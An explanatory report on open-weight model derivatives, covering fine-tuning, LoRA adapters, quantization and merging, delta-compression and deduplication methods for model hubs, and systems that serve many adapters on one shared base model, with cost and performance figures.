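# Open-weight model derivatives and the cheap serving of many fine-tunes: misuse and governance

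## Base models, fine-tunes and the costs of making, storing and running them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are numbers. A language model uses billions of them in multiplications and additions that turn input text into a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The original developer, the organisation that trained the model, set the weights in a long and expensive training run over a vast body of text. Once the developer publishes them, other people can build on the model without repeating that run, and they have done so hundreds of thousands of times.

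A base model is a published model that others build on. A derivative is anything they make from it by further training, combining, compressing or repackaging, and a modifier is the person or organisation that makes it. Most derivatives end up on a model hub, a site that stores and distributes models; the largest is Hugging Face. An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. The browser maker Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A modifier therefore usually gets the weights without being able to check what data they were trained on.

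### One base model and its descendants

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a base model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes (GB).

Suppose a hospital group downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion weights and wants its answers to follow the group's own clinical guidelines. Its engineers collect thousands of questions with good answers and continue the training on those. At each step, the training program runs the model on an example, measures how much probability the model gave to the right next word, works out which way each weight should move to raise that probability, and moves it slightly. The resulting model, called a fine-tune, has the same architecture and the same number of weights, but their values are somewhat different. In a real project of this kind, researchers in Lausanne built an open medical model with the Red Cross, tuned it to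 the organisation's humanitarian guidelines, and were preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

The hospital could instead leave the base model's weights alone and train a small add-on, an adapter, that sits beside them. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables. Suppose one such table, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. When the model runs, it computes with

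W′ = W + BA.

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but A and B together hold only 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W. Two tables this thin can express only a limited range of changes to W, though in practice the loss is often small. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which LoRA cut the number of trained parameters in a 175-billion-parameter model by four orders of magnitude and appeared to perform about as well as full fine-tuning.

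Next, a volunteer wants to run the medical fine-tune on a laptop with too little memory for it, so they make a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A simple quantization program divides the weights into small groups, stores one scale factor for each group, and rounds every weight to one of sixteen levels on that scale. Sixteen levels need four bits, so the file shrinks from 16 GB to a little over 4 GB. The rounding can't be undone, and the compressed model gives slightly different answers from the original.

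A third modifier, a group of Swahili speakers, has already fine-tuned the same base model on Swahili text. They want medical answers in Swahili but have no medical data in that language. They can merge the two fine-tunes. For every position in the file, they take the base model's weight and add a fraction of the medical fine-tune's delta (its weight minus the base weight) and a fraction of the Swahili fine-tune's delta. Merging requires arithmetic but no training. Some evidence suggests that the skills can combine. Chan and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers merged a model tuned for a language with a model tuned for a task, and the merged model could do the task in that language.

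| File | What the modifier did | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | nothing | 16 GB |
| Medical fine-tune, full copy | further training of all weights | 16 GB |
| Medical fine-tune, as an adapter | trained small added tables only | 0.13 GB |
| Compressed medical copy | rounded each weight to 4 bits | a little over 4 GB |
| Medical and Swahili merge | added two sets of changes to the base | 16 GB |

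The original developer may not know that any of these files exist. A model can also go through several rounds of modification by people who may not know each other. Longpre and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that about 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that are two or more rounds of modification away from the original.

### Making, storing and keeping ready

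Making, storing and running a model variant are separate costs. They fall for different reasons, and different people pay them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a study of what it takes to use a released model, similarly separates adaptation, storage and hosting, and running the model.

Whoever modifies a model pays for the examples, skilled labour and computing time. Computing is still a large expense for very large models. Full fine-tuning of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model takes 3.25 terabytes (TB) of memory, according to Solaiman and colleagues, about four times what it takes to load the model at 16 bits. Adapters and quantization during training each reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning sharply, and Chan and colleagues report that one combination of the two cut it fifteenfold. Merging also spreads the expense, since each group pays only for the ability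 it cares about, so the Swahili speakers in the example did not have to buy medical data.

Storing one file costs little, but the cost adds up across many files. A thousand full fine-tunes of the 16 GB model take up 16 TB, which fits on one large hard disk. A thousand adapters of the size in the table take up about 130 GB. These amounts hardly matter to a single modifier, but they matter to a hub, which keeps everyone's files and saves a lot of space if it can store each fine-tune as a small delta instead of a full copy.

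Keeping a variant ready to answer is the expensive part. To reply within a second or two, a server needs the model's weights already loaded into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), and they take up that memory whether or not anyone sends a request. *Beyond Release* gives a rule of thumb that running a model takes roughly 20% more memory than its weights alone, so the imaginary model, with 16 GB of weights, needs about 19 GB. A GPU with 80 GB, which cost around $25,000 when Solaiman and colleagues wrote, has room for four copies. A thousand fine-tunes would then occupy 250 GPUs, or $6.25 million of hardware, not counting servers or electricity, and most of it would sit idle if most variants get only a few requests a day. The operator could instead load each variant from disk when somebody asks for it, but the user would have to wait for 16 GB to load. With 4-bit copies, the same thousand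 variants fit on 63 GPUs, which is still expensive for a catalogue of seldom-used models. Engineers therefore looked for ways to run many fine-tunes on one shared copy of the base model.

The estimated cost for one large model is similar. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the 405-billion-parameter model needs at least eight such GPUs at 8 bits per weight and eleven at 16 bits, plus a twelfth for the longest inputs. That puts the hardware cost between $200,000 and $300,000. These prices are from early 2025, and chip and rental prices change quickly.

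Usage data also suggest that models are easier to store than to run. Tech.eu reports a Mozilla survey in which only 51% of developers who use open models get them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla blames the gap mostly on operational tooling and a lack of trust. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) matched models on Hugging Face with the public demonstration apps hosted there and found that just 2.24% of models were linked to even one app. These apps are only a rough sign of use, since a company can run a model privately without leaving any trace. Still, a very large share of published models seems to be stored but not used.

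### How many there are

The best-known count of fine-tuned language models dates from early 2025. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) found 447,457 fine-tunes among the language-model repositories on Hugging Face, or 99.64% of the total, which leaves about 1,600 base models. The fine-tunes took up 3,243 of 3,269 TB, or 99.22% of the storage. The researchers identified fine-tunes from the metadata that uploaders attach to their files, and they call the count conservative because some uploaders omit that metadata. The 99.64% applies only to the roughly 449,000 models in this comparison, and the same paper puts the hub at more than 1.5 million public models of all kinds.

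For 2026 the nearest equivalent is the app study by Wang, Wei and colleagues. They collected the hub's public metadata as of 3 February 2026 and found 2,556,240 model repositories. They recorded a link wherever a model's page named another model that it had been fine-tuned, adapted, merged or quantized from, and had 741,419 links after removing duplicates. This figure is not an update of the 447,457, because it covers image and audio models as well as language models, includes compressed copies, and can count a merge of two parents as two links. Each derivative with a declared parent accounts for at least one link, so no more than 29% of the repositories can have declared one. The others are original models or derivatives whose makers did not declare a parent, and nobody knows how many of these undeclared derivatives there are.

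The Hugging Face hub took more than 1,000 days from the start of tracking in March 2022 to reach its first million models, and 335 days to add the second million, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). It had passed 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an account of the company's autumn report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

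Counts of derivatives for a single model family vary widely by source, though each may be right under its own definition. In March, Hugging Face (2026) credited Alibaba's open-weight family with more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged with the family's name. A summer report quoted by Constellation Research gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones arriving each day. In August, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the number was above 300,000.

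Most variants attract few users. Hugging Face's spring report says that about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads. Its summer report puts the share at 85.6%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Growth in the number of models cannot explain the increase. Lifetime downloads do not fall, so a million models that had already passed 200 in the spring would still make up a third of the 2.96 million on the hub in the summer. Hugging Face presumably changed its method between the two reports.

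### Why people want so many

One general model is enough for many purposes, and the demand for variants comes from the uses it serves badly. Languages are the clearest example. No developer is likely to maintain separate versions for hundreds of languages, as Chan and colleagues note, but speakers can adapt a downloaded model themselves when doing so is cheap. Mozilla's report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Specialist work also creates demand for variants. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal.

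Private data is another reason. Laws or internal rules may bar a hospital or ministry from sending records to an outside company, but it can still use a model that runs on its own machines. No supplier can change or withdraw such a model. Hugging Face's spring report describes public institutions fine-tuning open-weight models on local data under their national laws. Independent researchers also benefit, since many experiments on how models learn require changing the weights. Chan and colleagues mention the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to infer that B is A. Researchers had to fine-tune models to discover it.

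Chan and colleagues argue that broad access might also have a political benefit. If only large companies and states can adapt capable models, those models will serve their purposes, whereas broad access would let civil society build its own, for example to check news reports. The evidence for the other benefits consists mostly of cases, often chosen by organisations with a stake in openness, such as Mozilla, which campaigns for it, and Hugging Face, which makes money from it. Some of the cases don't involve fine-tuning someone else's model. But the cases are real, and it is hard to see who would have built a Red Cross medical model or a Māori speech model if each had needed its own pretraining run.

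The low prices are available to everyone. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters, but further training can weaken these safeguards, by accident or on purpose. A fine-tune can also pick up a bias against a group of people from the data its maker chose. Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning raises the hazard from such models, and Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, writes with colleagues that a lower barrier to adapting models "can enable harmful model behavior". Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023, mainly about the cost of making a variant. Storage and serving have since become much cheaper too, so a company can now offer a thousand fine-tunes where it could once afford ten. Does that make it easier to put biased or unsafe variants in front of people, and if so, what can the original developers, the modifiers and the hosts do about it?

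## Storing many fine-tunes as small differences from one base model

A full fine-tune of an 8-billion-weight model takes up as much disk space as its base model, even though fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Wang and colleagues, who counted Hugging Face's fine-tunes in early 2025, subtracted one such base model from three of its fine-tunes, weight by weight, and found that most of the differences were zero or close to it. When they subtracted the same base from fine-tunes of an unrelated model with almost the same architecture, the differences were much larger and showed no clear structure. Fine-tunes of one base therefore share most of their information, so a storage system can keep the base once and record only what each fine-tune changed.

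### The storage formula

A fine-tune's delta is the difference between its weights and the base model's, so adding the delta to the base gives the fine-tune back. An uncompressed delta saves no space because it contains as many numbers as the full model. But it is easier to compress than the model because its numbers cluster near zero.

Let M be the size of one full model, K the number of fine-tunes, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the size of a compressed delta as a fraction of M. Full copies of all the fine-tunes take up K × M. One base model plus K compressed deltas takes up M + K × ρM, or

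(1 + ρK) × M,

which is the formula that Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, give for this kind of storage. Dividing the cost of full copies by this cost gives the saving, K / (1 + ρK). The bottom of that fraction is always larger than ρK, so the saving can never reach 1/ρ, however many fine-tunes there are.

Suppose each delta shrinks to an eighth of the model's size. Eight fine-tunes and their base then take up a quarter of the space of eight full copies, and a hundred take up a little over an eighth. The saving approaches eightfold as more fine-tunes are added but never reaches it. A single fine-tune takes up 1.125 times the space of a full copy, because it also needs the base. That matters to a company with one custom model but not to a hub, which stores the base anyway.

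### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation trains a small delta, called an adapter, without ever creating a full-sized one. For a table of weights with n rows and m columns, a full delta has n × m numbers and an adapter of rank r has r × (n + m). The hospital's adapter has thin tables 16 numbers wide, so its rank is 16, and it is 0.78% of the size of the full table. An adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so for the same table, a rank-128 adapter is 6.25% of the full size and a rank-2,048 adapter is as big as the full table.

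Training a model in full gives the best quality, but compressing the delta into a low-rank adapter afterwards can lose much of the gain. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Meta's Llama 2-7B (2023) and its chat version. On a set of school maths word problems, the base model scored 13.6% and the chat version 22.7%. The closest approximation of the chat version at rank 16, which the paper describes as the most common choice, scored 7.1%, below the base model. At rank 128 it scored 17.8%. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over too many independent directions for an adapter's two thin tables to capture.

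Training an adapter from scratch works much better, but it can still fall short of full fine-tuning on hard material. Li and colleagues trained an adapter on the same very large set of maths problems that others had used to fully fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model. The full fine-tune scored 88.9% on the word problems and the adapter 74.4%, even at rank 512. This was one adapter with one choice of training settings, so better settings might narrow the gap.

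Many people who modify models still choose full fine-tunes over adapters. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of 2,307 models with readable descriptions on a public leaderboard were described as using LoRA alone. Wang and colleagues found adapters in 22% of a random sample of 1,742 Hugging Face repositories, but these adapters took up less than 0.1% of the storage. Adapters hardly need further compression, so the research has concentrated on full fine-tunes.

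### BitDelta: one bit per weight

BitDelta, from 2024, is a crude method that keeps only the sign of each weight in the delta, which takes one bit. For each table of weights, it also stores one ordinary number, a scale equal to the average size of the changes. Suppose four entries of a delta are +0.0004, −0.0002, +0.0009 and −0.0005. Their average size is 0.0005, so BitDelta stores the signs and that number, and later reconstructs the entries as +0.0005, −0.0005, +0.0005 and −0.0005. The average size is the single scale that minimizes the total squared error.

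In a second step, the program feeds 800 short passages of general web text to both the original fine-tune and the compressed one, and adjusts the scales until their outputs match as closely as possible. The signs stay fixed, so the program learns only one number per table, and the procedure takes about ten minutes for a 70-billion-weight model.

The delta for Llama 2-7B takes up 1.24 GB against 13.48 GB for the full model, which makes it about 11 times smaller, rather than the 16 times expected from storing one bit in place of sixteen. Liu and colleagues left the vocabulary tables, which turn words into numbers and back, uncompressed, partly because a modifier may have added words, so that the tables no longer line up with the base model's.

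After compression, the chat version of Llama 2-7B scored 20.2% on the maths problems, keeping a little under three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning. It kept almost all of the gain on a test of common misconceptions. Most of the 17 fine-tunes in the study came through similarly well, but one fell from 68.8% to 57.7% on the maths problems, so a good average across models does not reliably predict how any particular one will do.

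### D-QRELO: heavier training and bigger deltas

The fine-tunes in the BitDelta study had small deltas, and modifiers have since trained on much more data. To test the effect of more data, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-weight model on 100,000, 300,000, 5 million and 14 million maths examples. The average size of a change to a weight rose more than fourfold, from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and the changes became less regular. Both trends make the changes harder to compress. Larger changes are a problem because doubling every change also doubles the error from replacing it with a sign and a scale.

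D-QRELO begins as BitDelta does, with signs and an average, and then corrects for the errors that remain. In the four-number example, these errors are −0.0001, +0.0003, +0.0004 and zero, smaller than the changes themselves. The program approximates the whole table of errors with two thin tables, much like an adapter's. All of this is arithmetic on the weights, so compressing the model requires no sample text or training run.

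The signs take up 1/16 of the model's size. In the main tests the thin tables take up another 1/16, so ρ is 1/8 and the saving is less than eightfold. In Li and colleagues' tests on five heavily trained models, D-QRELO kept an average of about 94% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The best earlier method kept 86% at the same size. BitDelta kept 44%, but the comparison is not quite fair because it used half the space.

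Compression reduced accuracy more on harder problems. When one 8-billion-weight reasoning model was compressed with D-QRELO, its accuracy fell from 90% to 79% on competition-style maths and from 44% to 24% on questions from a selective American contest. A user who tried only easy questions might not notice the loss. Li and colleagues add that simpler methods may do about as well for lightly trained fine-tunes, whose deltas are small.

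### Lossless compression

BitDelta and D-QRELO return an approximation of the fine-tune, but a model hub needs to return the exact file the uploader sent. Wang and colleagues report that Hugging Face told them lossy compression was not acceptable for model storage. Their system, zLLM, recovers every bit.

It relies on the way computers store weights. In the most common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight give the rough magnitude, and seven give the digits. A small change to a weight usually alters only the last few digits. The program lines up each weight of the fine-tune with the same weight in the base and applies an operation called XOR, which writes 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ:

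| | Sign | Magnitude | Digits | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's weight | 0 | 01111010 | 1001101 | 0.0500 |
| Fine-tune's weight | 0 | 01111010 | 1001110 | 0.0503 |
| XOR of the two | 0 | 00000000 | 0000011 | |

Applying XOR to the bits of a fine-tune and its base model gives mostly zeros, and an ordinary compression program compresses long runs of zeros well. To recover the fine-tune, the hub decompresses the result and applies XOR with the base again. The number of differing bits also helps indicate which base model a fine-tune came from.

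zLLM first removes exact duplicates. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every file and discards repeats, which are common because people upload unmodified copies of popular models. On the whole hub, 1.18 million of 5.69 million model files were duplicates. zLLM then does the same for each table of weights, since people who modify a model sometimes leave parts of it unchanged. It uses XOR for tables that are similar but not identical. If it cannot find a suitable base model, it compresses the model without one.

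zLLM cut the storage needed for the 1,742 sampled models (20.16 TB) by 49.5%. Removing duplicate files saved 3.8%, and the best existing method that compresses each model separately saved about 35%. Lossless methods can save only so much because further training scrambles the last few digits of most weights, leaving bits that look random and can't be compressed.

The savings depend heavily on the choice of base. In *TensorDex*, a project by much of the same team, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed five variants of a 3-billion-weight model against the original base and saved 29%. Pairing each variant with the model it most resembled saved 47%. A fine-tune of a fine-tune, for example, is often closer to its immediate parent than to the original base. Different tables within one model can also have their closest matches in different models.

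Most uploaders do not name a base model, so a hub often lacks the information to make these pairings. Lan and colleagues found a base model named in 25.8% of Hugging Face's repositories in March 2026, and in fewer than 12% of the less popular ones. Their system, TensorDex, does not need these labels. It makes an 8-kilobyte fingerprint of every table, uses the fingerprints to estimate how well any two tables would compress against each other, and picks a base for each table separately. On 2,890 sampled models it saved 70.5% of storage space, compared with 53.4% for zLLM (since published as *ZipLLM*). About two thirds of that improvement came from better pairing and the rest from a stronger compression program.

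### One hundred variants of Llama 2-7B

A company that keeps 100 variants of Llama 2-7B as full copies needs 100 × 13.48 GB, or 1,348 GB. With BitDelta it needs the 13.48 GB base and 100 deltas of 1.24 GB, about 137 GB in total. If it had trained rank-16 adapters instead, each would take roughly 0.78% of the model's size, or 0.105 GB, and the total including the base would be about 24 GB.

The other rows are rougher estimates. The D-QRELO figure comes from the formula with ρ set to 1/8, and the lossless figures assume that these variants would compress as well as the average model in each study's sample.

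| Storage method | Total for 100 variants | Saving | Returns the exact fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 1,348 GB | none | yes |
| zLLM | about 680 GB | 2 times | yes |
| TensorDex | about 400 GB | 3.4 times | yes |
| D-QRELO at 1/8 | about 182 GB | 7.4 times | no |
| BitDelta | about 137 GB | 9.8 times | no |
| Rank-16 adapters | about 24 GB | 56 times | yes, if trained as adapters |

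The size reduction in the BitDelta row does not carry over to newer models. In *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025) applied BitDelta to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and got a 2.97 GB file, only about five times smaller than the model. Llama 3.1's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, and its uncompressed vocabulary tables alone take up 2.1 GB. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov's own variant gives each row or column of a weight table its own scale, which adds almost nothing to the size. It scored slightly higher than BitDelta on average for two of three models, but the tests were multiple-choice, of a kind that base models already do well on. Liu and colleagues excluded such tests from their study because a good score may come from the base model rather than the delta.

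### Where the savings shrink

A delta can restore a fine-tune only when it is added to the exact base model it was computed from. Adding it to a later version of that model produces different weights from the ones the modifier trained. A storage system also can't just delete a base when its uploader withdraws it, because every fine-tune stored as a delta from that base would become unreadable. TensorDex instead makes another model's table the new base and recompresses the tables that depended on the old one. It also limits each delta to a single base, so restoring a model never requires working back through a chain of earlier versions.

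Merged models compress less well. When a modifier adds two adapters of rank 16 into one model, the combined change can have rank 32. A merge of ten can reach rank 160, which takes nearly 8% of the storage of a full table with 4,096 rows and columns. Merges of full fine-tunes have full-sized deltas. The hub could in principle store such a merge as a recipe listing the parent models and the fraction of each, but only if the modifier had recorded it exactly.

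XOR compares weights stored in the same format, so it can't directly compare a 4-bit quantized copy with a 16-bit base. Many repositories hold several quantized copies of a single model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a hub could keep the original and the quantization settings and produce the quantized copies on request, which would save storage but use more computing.

A model compressed with a lossy method is in effect a new derivative, so its makers have to test it again. The usual benchmarks cover knowledge, maths and instruction following, and may not reveal a loss of safety training, a risk that Liu and colleagues raise about their own method, BitDelta.

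### What hubs do in practice

BitDelta, D-QRELO, zLLM and TensorDex are research prototypes. Hugging Face uses a simpler system, described on its *Deduplication* page. It cuts each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes, hashes each one, and stores identical chunks once, even when they come from different repositories. It chooses where to cut based on the file's content, so inserting a few bytes near the beginning changes only one chunk. The page describes no method for storing one model as a difference from another.

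The chunk system replaced one that stored whole files. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024) explains that under the old system, someone who edited one line of metadata in a file of several gigabytes had to upload the whole file again. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reports that the chunk system became the default for new users in May 2025, and that by July the company had moved 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes (20,000 terabytes) to it.

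Chunking saves much more space on repeated uploads than on fine-tunes. A 64-kilobyte chunk holds about 32,000 weights at 16 bits, and it no longer matches if training has changed even one of them. In one repository that holds compressed copies of a single model, Hugging Face's system cut 191 GB to 97 GB, according to Wang and colleagues. When they ran a similar chunking program over their sample of 1,742 models, it removed only 12.1%. In Hugging Face's *Visualizing XLM-RoBERTa Finetune Dedupe*, the overlap among a small family of full fine-tunes was about 17%. The advantage of the chunk system is that it needs no information about which model came from which, and no stored model has to be reconstructed from another.

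Hugging Face has good reason to want larger storage savings. Its hub's models and datasets together grew from 0.28 PB in 2023 to over 76 PB at the end of 2025, according to Lan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had forecast that models alone would pass 1,000 PB by then. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists extra public storage starting at $12 per terabyte a month. At that retail price, 76 PB would cost about $900,000 a month.

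The company with 100 variants would save much less on storage. At the same price, its 1,348 GB of full copies would cost about $16 a month, and the BitDelta version under $2. Hugging Face's smallest plan is 1 TB, so the actual saving would be even smaller. Compressed deltas could save the company much more on GPU memory.

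## Running many fine-tunes on one shared copy of the base model

An adapter saves GPU memory only while the server keeps it separate from the base model. An operator who adds it into the weights, W′ = W + BA, gets another full 16 GB model. But the server never needs W′ itself. It needs W′ multiplied by x, the list of 4,096 numbers that represents a piece of text at that point in the model, and

W′x = Wx + B(Ax).

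Wx involves only the base model, so every fine-tune can use the same copy of W. Fine-tunes differ in the B(Ax) term. To compute it, the GPU multiplies x by A to get 16 numbers, then multiplies those by B to get 4,096 again. This takes 131,072 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for Wx. Multiplying B by A first would take 268 million and produce a table as large as W.

The same method works for the delta D of a full fine-tune, since (W + D)x = Wx + Dx. An 80 GB GPU could hold Llama 2-7B and 40 of its BitDelta deltas with about 17 GB to spare, but only four full copies of the model. D has as many entries as W, however, so the GPU has to multiply by two full-sized matrices. Adapters save arithmetic as well as memory, and most of the engineering has gone into them. Running many fine-tunes on one shared base in this way is called multi-adapter serving.

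### One request, step by step

Suppose a nurse at the hospital group asks its medical fine-tune a question. The hospital's software sends the server the question and the name of the adapter, and the server looks up which file the name refers to. If the adapter is already in GPU memory, work can start at once. If it is in main memory, the larger and cheaper memory attached to the ordinary processor (CPU), the server copies it to the GPU. Otherwise the server has to fetch the file from storage first.

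Copying an adapter for a 7-billion-weight model from main memory to the GPU takes about 2 milliseconds, according to Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) in *Punica*, one of the first systems of this kind. One step of text generation, which adds one token (a word or piece of a word) to every answer in progress, takes around 30 milliseconds. The GPU keeps working on other people's answers while the adapter arrives, and the nurse's request joins them at the next step.

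The GPU then processes the question and produces the first token of the answer. For every later token it runs the model again, computing Wx + B(Ax) wherever the adapter changes a table. It caches some intermediate results for all the earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows with the length of the conversation and uses GPU memory that could otherwise hold adapters. When the answer is complete, the server frees the cache. The adapter can stay on the GPU until the server needs the space for something else.

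Existing servers still commonly keep some adapters on the GPU and load the others from main memory when a request specifies them, according to *LoRAForge* (2026).

### Different adapters in one batch

GPUs are far more efficient when they process many requests in a batch. In the *Punica* tests, one generation step took 11 milliseconds for a single short request and only 13 for a batch of 32. Servers could once batch requests only if they were all for the same model. Thirty-two requests for 32 different fine-tunes would have needed 32 separate steps, or about 350 milliseconds, to add one token to each answer.

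Splitting the calculation removes that restriction. Suppose a batch holds two questions for the hospital's adapter (H) and one for the Swahili adapter (S):

y₁ = Wx₁ + B_H(A_H x₁)

y₂ = Wx₂ + B_H(A_H x₂)

y₃ = Wx₃ + B_S(A_S x₃)

The server puts x₁, x₂ and x₃ in one table and multiplies them all by W in a single operation. It then computes the three small corrections and adds each one to the matching result. The corrections use different tables, and standard GPU routines handle a batch of mismatched small multiplications badly. Chen, Ye and colleagues wrote a GPU program that runs these multiplications together and groups requests that share an adapter.

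On one GPU with a 7-billion-weight model, Punica produced about 1,044 tokens a second, whether the requests all used one adapter or each used its own. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, produced 1,140 with the base model alone. On a 70-billion-weight model spread over eight GPUs, vLLM fell from 457 tokens a second to between 21 and 25 when the requests were for different fine-tunes, because it had to treat each as a separate model, while Punica stayed above 440.

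*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) addressed the memory problem at about the same time. The system keeps every adapter in main memory and copies to the GPU only the ones that the current batch needs. It divides free GPU memory into small pages that can hold either adapters or conversation caches, and it checks the queue to fetch adapters in advance. One 80 GB GPU served 2,000 adapters of a 7-billion-weight model at 7.61 requests a second, compared with 8.05 for five adapters. With full merged copies instead, the same GPU handled 2.04 requests a second for five variants and ran out of memory at 100.

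Throughput stopped falling at around 100 adapters because a batch holds a limited number of requests. The number of adapters in use at any moment therefore stays about the same however many are waiting in main memory. Most of the test traffic was artificial. The one real log came from a site offering about 26 separate models, each treated as an adapter.

### A million adapters and the first user's wait

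The largest published catalogue is in *MinT* (Mind Lab, 2026), which describes a system for training and serving adapters. Mind Lab built a million adapter files for one 30-billion-weight model, opened a sample of 256 and found no errors. Each file has rank 1, the smallest possible, and takes up about 106 MB. The million files take up about 106 TB, compared with about 61,000 TB for a million full copies of the model. Storing all the adapters at Hugging Face's retail price would cost about $1,270 a month.

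A request can name any of the million, but very few are ready to answer at any moment:

| Where the adapter is | How many in Mind Lab's tests | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1,000,000 | fetch the file, load it, copy it to the GPU |
| Main memory of one four-GPU server | up to 550 | copy it to the GPU |
| The current GPU batch | up to 64 | nothing |

Mind Lab sent one server requests for 64 different adapters at once. The 95th-percentile response time, within which 19 in 20 requests finished, was 21.35 seconds when the adapters were already in main memory and 199.81 seconds when the server had to load them from storage. In earlier tests, the gap was about as wide with 1,000 adapters in the catalogue as with 100,000.

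The delay comes largely from the server loading new adapters one at a time. In a test with 16 adapters, the first load finished after 1.4 seconds and the last after 23.3. Much of that time was due to the file format, which stored each adapter as 37,248 tiny tables. Mind Lab repacked these into 672 larger tables of almost the same total size, which cut the time per load from 1.4 seconds to about 0.16. The user's wait shrinks by less than that because the request still has to queue, and the server still has to fetch the file and write the answer.

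Loading adapters also slows down everyone else on the server. When Mind Lab added 16 new adapters during normal traffic, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token among existing users rose from 0.55 seconds to 20.8 seconds. Mind Lab removed the worst stalls by loading new adapters gradually and hiding them until they were ready, but 32 new adapters took almost seven minutes to become available. An operator can therefore store a seldom-used variant for almost nothing, as long as its users will accept a slow start.

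### Fitting more adapters into memory

Many recent models are harder to serve this way. A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. An adapter for such a model may need a pair of thin tables for every expert, including those a given token doesn't use. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *InfiniLoRA* that 100 GB of GPU memory holds 474 adapters of rank 64 for a conventional 8-billion-weight model, but only 16 for a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, each about a tenth of the size of the model it modifies.

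When the adapters in use fill the available space, a request for another one has to wait until an answer finishes. Chen, Ruan and colleagues served 256 adapters of an older mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs, which had room for only a small share of the adapters at once. The 95th-percentile wait for the first token was hundreds of seconds. The GPUs were also underused, because requests that could have filled out a batch were waiting in the queue. InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate GPUs, which compute the corrections and send them back to the servers running the base model. It handled about three times as many requests on average within the same time limits.

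The other approach is to make the adapters smaller. *Compress then Serve* (Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this using structure that adapters of the same base have in common. It sorts the adapters into groups and gives each group one shared pair of thin tables, U and V. Each adapter then keeps only a small square table, Σ, chosen so that UΣV is as close as possible to the original BA. For the same table with 4,096 rows and columns, a thousand rank-16 adapters need 131 million numbers. With 25 groups and shared tables 15 numbers wide, they need about 3.3 million, or 2.5% as many. Most of those are in the shared tables, which stay on the GPU permanently.

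With more than 1,000 adapters, the system kept 80% of the throughput of a single fine-tune merged into its base, and was 1.6 times as fast as serving the adapters uncompressed. The test conditions were fairly easy, since each request was for only ten tokens and the adapters were filled with random numbers. Gabrielsson and colleagues also limited the system to 40% of the memory on an 80 GB GPU to imitate cheaper hardware. This limit makes swapping more frequent and compression more useful.

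They tested quality separately, on 1,000 real adapters they had trained for different language tasks. At the recommended settings, the compressed versions kept at least 99% of the original scores, and some did better than the originals, even though UΣV could differ from BA by more than half. An adapter can evidently lose a lot of detail without getting worse at its task, though these scores give little information about its other behaviour.

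### Why mixed batches run slower

*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on recent software, using more different adapters in a large batch slows generation considerably. With the batch held at 256 requests, raising the number of different adapters from 8 to 128 increased the time for a generation step from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a 3-billion-weight model and from 35.7 to 80.0 on a 7-billion-weight one. For the smaller model, that is a drop from about 11,700 tokens a second to 5,200, excluding the time spent reading prompts. The 2023 *Punica* tests showed little of this effect, possibly because they capped batches at 32 requests.

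Part of the slowdown occurs because vLLM reserves enough GPU work for the whole batch every time it runs an adapter. An adapter with ten requests needs one block of sixteen rows, but in a batch of 256 it gets sixteen blocks, and fifteen of them compute nothing. Li, Wang and colleagues reduced the reserved work to roughly what the largest group of requests for one adapter needs. With 128 adapters, that alone more than doubled throughput on both models without changing the calculation.

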